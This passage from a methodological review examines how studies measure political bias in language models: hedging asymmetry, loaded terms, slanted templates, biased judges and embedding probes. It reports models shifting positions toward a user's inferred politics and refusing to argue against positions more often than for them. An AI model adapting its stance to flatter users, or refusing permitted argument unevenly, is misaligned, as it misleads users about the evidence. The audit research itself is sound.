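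*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the two formats, using seven open-weight models' multiple-choice answers and judges' ratings of their open answers on the same five-point scale. The two correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side in 70.6% of cases. The formats thus measure something in common, but an auditor could not safely use one to predict the other. The scale's midpoint let the models stay neutral in both formats, so answers to a test with no neutral option might differ more from open answers.

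Defenders of forced choice can reply that a hedged answer can still favor one side. A chatbot asked to argue for a higher minimum wage might write, "Higher pay lifts working people out of poverty." When asked to argue against it, the same chatbot might write, "Higher pay may, in some cases, reduce employment." It has argued both sides as requested but presented the case for the increase more confidently. An audit that counts every hedged answer as neutral will miss this bias.

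Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models argue for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. A judge model rated the texts against a position as more hedged than those for it in every language, with an overall difference of 0.43 points on a five-point scale. The models also refused to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for one, though three models accounted for most of the refusals.

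"For" and "against" do not correspond to left and right here. One topic pairs support for democratic governance with opposition to it, so some of the extra hedging may reflect a reluctance to attack widely held values. Equal hedging is a fair standard only if the two cases are equally well supported, because it is accurate to hedge a claim that the evidence contradicts. One-sided hedging is better evidence of bias on questions of value, or where the evidence is equally uncertain on both sides.

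Forced-choice questions can show which side a model picks when it has to choose, but they don't settle this dispute because they remove hedging from the data, whether or not the hedging was fair. To find out what users see, an auditor needs to collect open-ended answers and score position and hedging separately for each side.

### Questions that use one side's words

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's position follows the user's choice of terms, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in such terms. The questions covered ten topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, with 23 combinations of topic and country because not every topic applied to every country. Ten models answered each question five times, both by multiple choice and in open text.

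The table shows how often a model supported one side of an issue with one set of terms and the opposing side with the other set.

| Models | Multiple choice | Open text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The average for the closed models is misleading because they differed so much. GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

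Some switches may be random. When the researchers repeated the same multiple-choice question with contested terms, Qwen 3.6 27B contradicted itself in 10.9% of cases, and the others did so in at most 8.7%. But random variation would not consistently favour the side whose terms the question used, and all ten models moved toward that side in both formats, by 0.16 to 1.55 points on the five-point scale. The effect was largest for questions about Gaza and gun control, at about one point, and smallest for immigration, at 0.28.

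The rest of each question stayed fixed, as in the grammatical rewrites of policy statements, but the terms were not always synonyms. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that contested labels can carry their own descriptions or assumptions. For example, "illegal immigrants" draws attention to a breach of the law, which some people would consider relevant to the policy. The experiment therefore shows that a model responds to politically loaded words, but not that it changes its position for reasons of style alone.

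A loaded term may also suggest what the user believes. The researchers also kept the questions unchanged but described the user as liberal or conservative. The difference between the two conditions ranged from 0.61 to 1.48 points, depending on the model. Some of the effect of such terms could therefore come from models adapting to the beliefs they infer the user holds, though the study did not test this.

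Changing the claims in a question affected the open-weight models more than changing its terms. Questions that emphasised, say, pressure on public services or the economic benefits of immigration produced an average difference of 1.22 points, compared with 0.88 for contested terms. Those questions differed in content as well as wording, so they are less useful for separating style from stance.

The multiple-choice format fixed the style of the answers. In the open-text format, three language models rated each answer's position, but nobody measured its hedging, formality or tone. An answer that repeated the user's term might have seemed more favourable to the user's side even if its position was unchanged.

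The share of open-text pairs that switched sides also depended on the judge, ranging from 7.8% to 20.5% for the open-weight models. All three judges were among the ten models tested, so each rated some of its own answers. The average shift was more reliable, remaining positive for every model when each judge was used alone.

To check the ratings, members of the research team rated 200 answers from the open-weight models. Their consensus correlated with the judges' median rating at 0.85, and 95% of the ratings were within one point. The team and the judges agreed on which side an answer took in 80.5% of cases. They disagreed on the other 19.5%, about twice the 9.8% of pairs that switched sides in open text. Many of these disagreements may involve answers close to neutral, but the check is too coarse to confirm an exact switching rate. It also did not cover the closed models, where the judges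 agreed less.

### When a neutral question leans

Even a question meant to be neutral can be slanted. Many audits build their questions from templates such as "Give me a description of X", replacing X with a phrase for each topic. Chalkidis compared 2,700 such prompts with 2,700 that Claude Opus 4.8 had written from detailed instructions and real examples. Both sets covered six topics and three tasks: writing, seeking information and asking for an opinion. Both included neutral prompts and prompts that favoured each side.

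Three judge models placed each answer on a scale from 1 (entirely on one side) to 5 (entirely on the other). Chalkidis then calculated

lean = average score − 3,

so 0 is the midpoint and the extremes are −2 and 2. The following results are for GPT-5.4 mini with neutral prompts. Negative values favour urgent climate action, more open immigration or Russia, and positive values favour the opposite side, which for the war is Ukraine.

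| Topic and task | Templates | Prompts by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change, information | −1.63 | −0.39 |
| Climate change, opinion | −1.03 | −0.30 |
| Climate change, writing | −1.56 | −0.06 |
| Russia and Ukraine, information | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Russia and Ukraine, opinion | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| Russia and Ukraine, writing | 1.36 | 0.02 |
| Immigration, information | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Immigration, opinion | −0.09 | −0.02 |
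| Immigration, writing | −0.46 | 0.00 |

Across all 18 combinations of topic and task, answers to the neutral templates averaged 0.48 points from the midpoint, compared with 0.07 for answers to Claude's prompts. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the difference between the methods.

Chalkidis traces much of this to the phrases inserted into the templates. The neutral climate phrase was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which may imply that a response is needed. When the task was to provide information, templates with this phrase produced the same lean (−1.63) as templates written to favour climate action. The phrase for the war referred to "the Russian invasion", which GPT-5.4 mini may have treated as criticism of Russia.

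Chalkidis concludes that templates overstate a model's leanings. That is true only if Claude's prompts give a more accurate result, which the comparison alone cannot show. Those prompts may have encouraged more cautious answers in some other way, since they differed from the templates in length, register and naturalness as well as in the inserted phrases. Changing one inserted phrase at a time would give a clearer estimate of its effect.

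The study also ignored the style of the answers, and its scale combines several kinds of neutrality. A score of 3 can mean that an answer presented both sides, was noncommittal or was ambivalent. An average of 0 can also occur when answers favouring opposite sides cancel out. The judges agreed less about the answers to Claude's prompts (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about the answers to the templates (0.91). Chalkidis links this to more hedged and nuanced answers, which suggests that hedging, which the study did not score, still affected the measurement.

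People checked the prompts but not the answers. Three annotators compared 120 sets, each containing a real prompt, a template and a prompt written by Claude, with ties allowed. They judged the real prompt most realistic 39.2% of the time, Claude's 36.1% and the template 24.7%. Two people also tried to identify the stance each prompt was meant to convey. Their labels matched the intended ones with a kappa of 0.97 for Claude's prompts and 0.69 for the templates. They sometimes saw a stance in templates that were meant to be neutral, as GPT-5.4 mini apparently did.

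### Judges with leanings of their own

A judge with a political leaning could misjudge even a balanced answer. To reduce this risk, Chalkidis used judges from China, Europe and the United States, none made by the developers of the tested models, and took a majority vote. The judges agreed least about the war in Ukraine, with agreement scores of 0.60 for the templates and 0.72 for Claude's prompts. The Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, differed from the other two more than they differed from each other.

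That pattern could reflect a political leaning, but it does not show which judge was right. Chalkidis did not compare the judges' ratings with human ratings of the answers.

Mirrored answers, such as the two blunt ones about the minimum wage, would be a more direct test. If a judge gives the supporting answer a 5, it should give the opposing one a 1. A 2 would suggest that the judge treats the sides differently. Repeating the test with hedged versions would show whether the judge also treats hedging differently depending on the side.

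Amayuelas and colleagues found that the choice of judge can change the overall result without changing which topics show imbalances. They used Anthropic's procedure to compare the help that models gave to each side, and three judges from different developers rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of the same pairs as even-handed. All three found the imbalances concentrated on the same topics and running in the same direction. The judge chosen for the main analysis rated between 60% and 75% of pairs as even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, and more than 82% on every other topic.

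### Placing neutral texts between two sides

For their main measurement, Amayuelas and colleagues used a linear probe on text embeddings instead of a judge. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten texts for a position, ten against it and ten in response to neutral requests. The researchers trained the probe to separate the texts for the position from those against it, then used it to place each response to a neutral request on a scale from −1 (resembles the case against) to 1 (resembles the case for). The average of these scores is the model's *neutral point* for that topic and language.

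The model's own texts thus serve as the standard of comparison, so the researchers do not have to decide what a left-wing or right-wing text looks like in each language. If the model's neutral texts about immigration resemble its case for immigration more closely in Spanish than in Thai, its neutral point differs between the two languages.

Across 11 models, 14 topics and 16 languages, language and its interactions accounted for 62% of the systematic variation, topic for 26%, and model for 12%. The effect of a language depended on the topic, so no language was consistently closer to one side. The models shared much of the pattern. Each model's results had a mean correlation of 0.61 with the average of the other ten.

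However, systematic variation made up only 12% of the total, so language explained about 7% of all the variation. The other 88% of the total came from differences between texts by the same model on the same topic in the same language. The split stayed the same when the researchers turned off random sampling, so most of these differences were due to the wording of the requests rather than chance.

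The requests for neutral texts used interchangeable expressions such as "about", "regarding" and "concerning". After a correction for sampling noise, changing this expression moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, about twice as much as changing the model (0.085) but less than changing the language (0.284). Some of the language effect may come from the translations, since the researchers used only one translation of each phrase.

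Three people rated texts in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian without seeing the probe's scores. For individual texts, each person's ratings correlated with the probe's scores at only 0.31 to 0.37, while people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.64. For averages by topic, the correlation with the probe was 0.51 to 0.77. The method is therefore better suited to comparing topics than to labelling a particular answer. Nobody checked the other 12 languages this way.

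The probe may also have learned style. It had only 20 argued texts in each case, so many different directions could separate them, as with Frank's 48 prompts. It worked on texts left out of its training, with an average AUC of 0.792, but so would a probe that had learned a consistent difference in style. The researchers varied the genre of the texts and found nearly the same pattern after rebalancing the most influential part of the prompts, but they did not control for hedging.

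The texts against a position contain more hedging, so a probe may learn to associate cautious language with the case against and place cautious neutral texts on that side. A similar objection applies to the partisan scores that Tam found for neutral answers. In this study, differences in hedging between languages could also move the neutral point without any change in position.

The 0.43-point gap in hedging came from a judge model's ratings, so it only roughly indicates the size of the problem. A more direct check would be to train the probe on equally hedged texts for and against each position, then score the same neutral texts again. If the neutral points moved towards the centre, that would show that hedging had influenced the original result.
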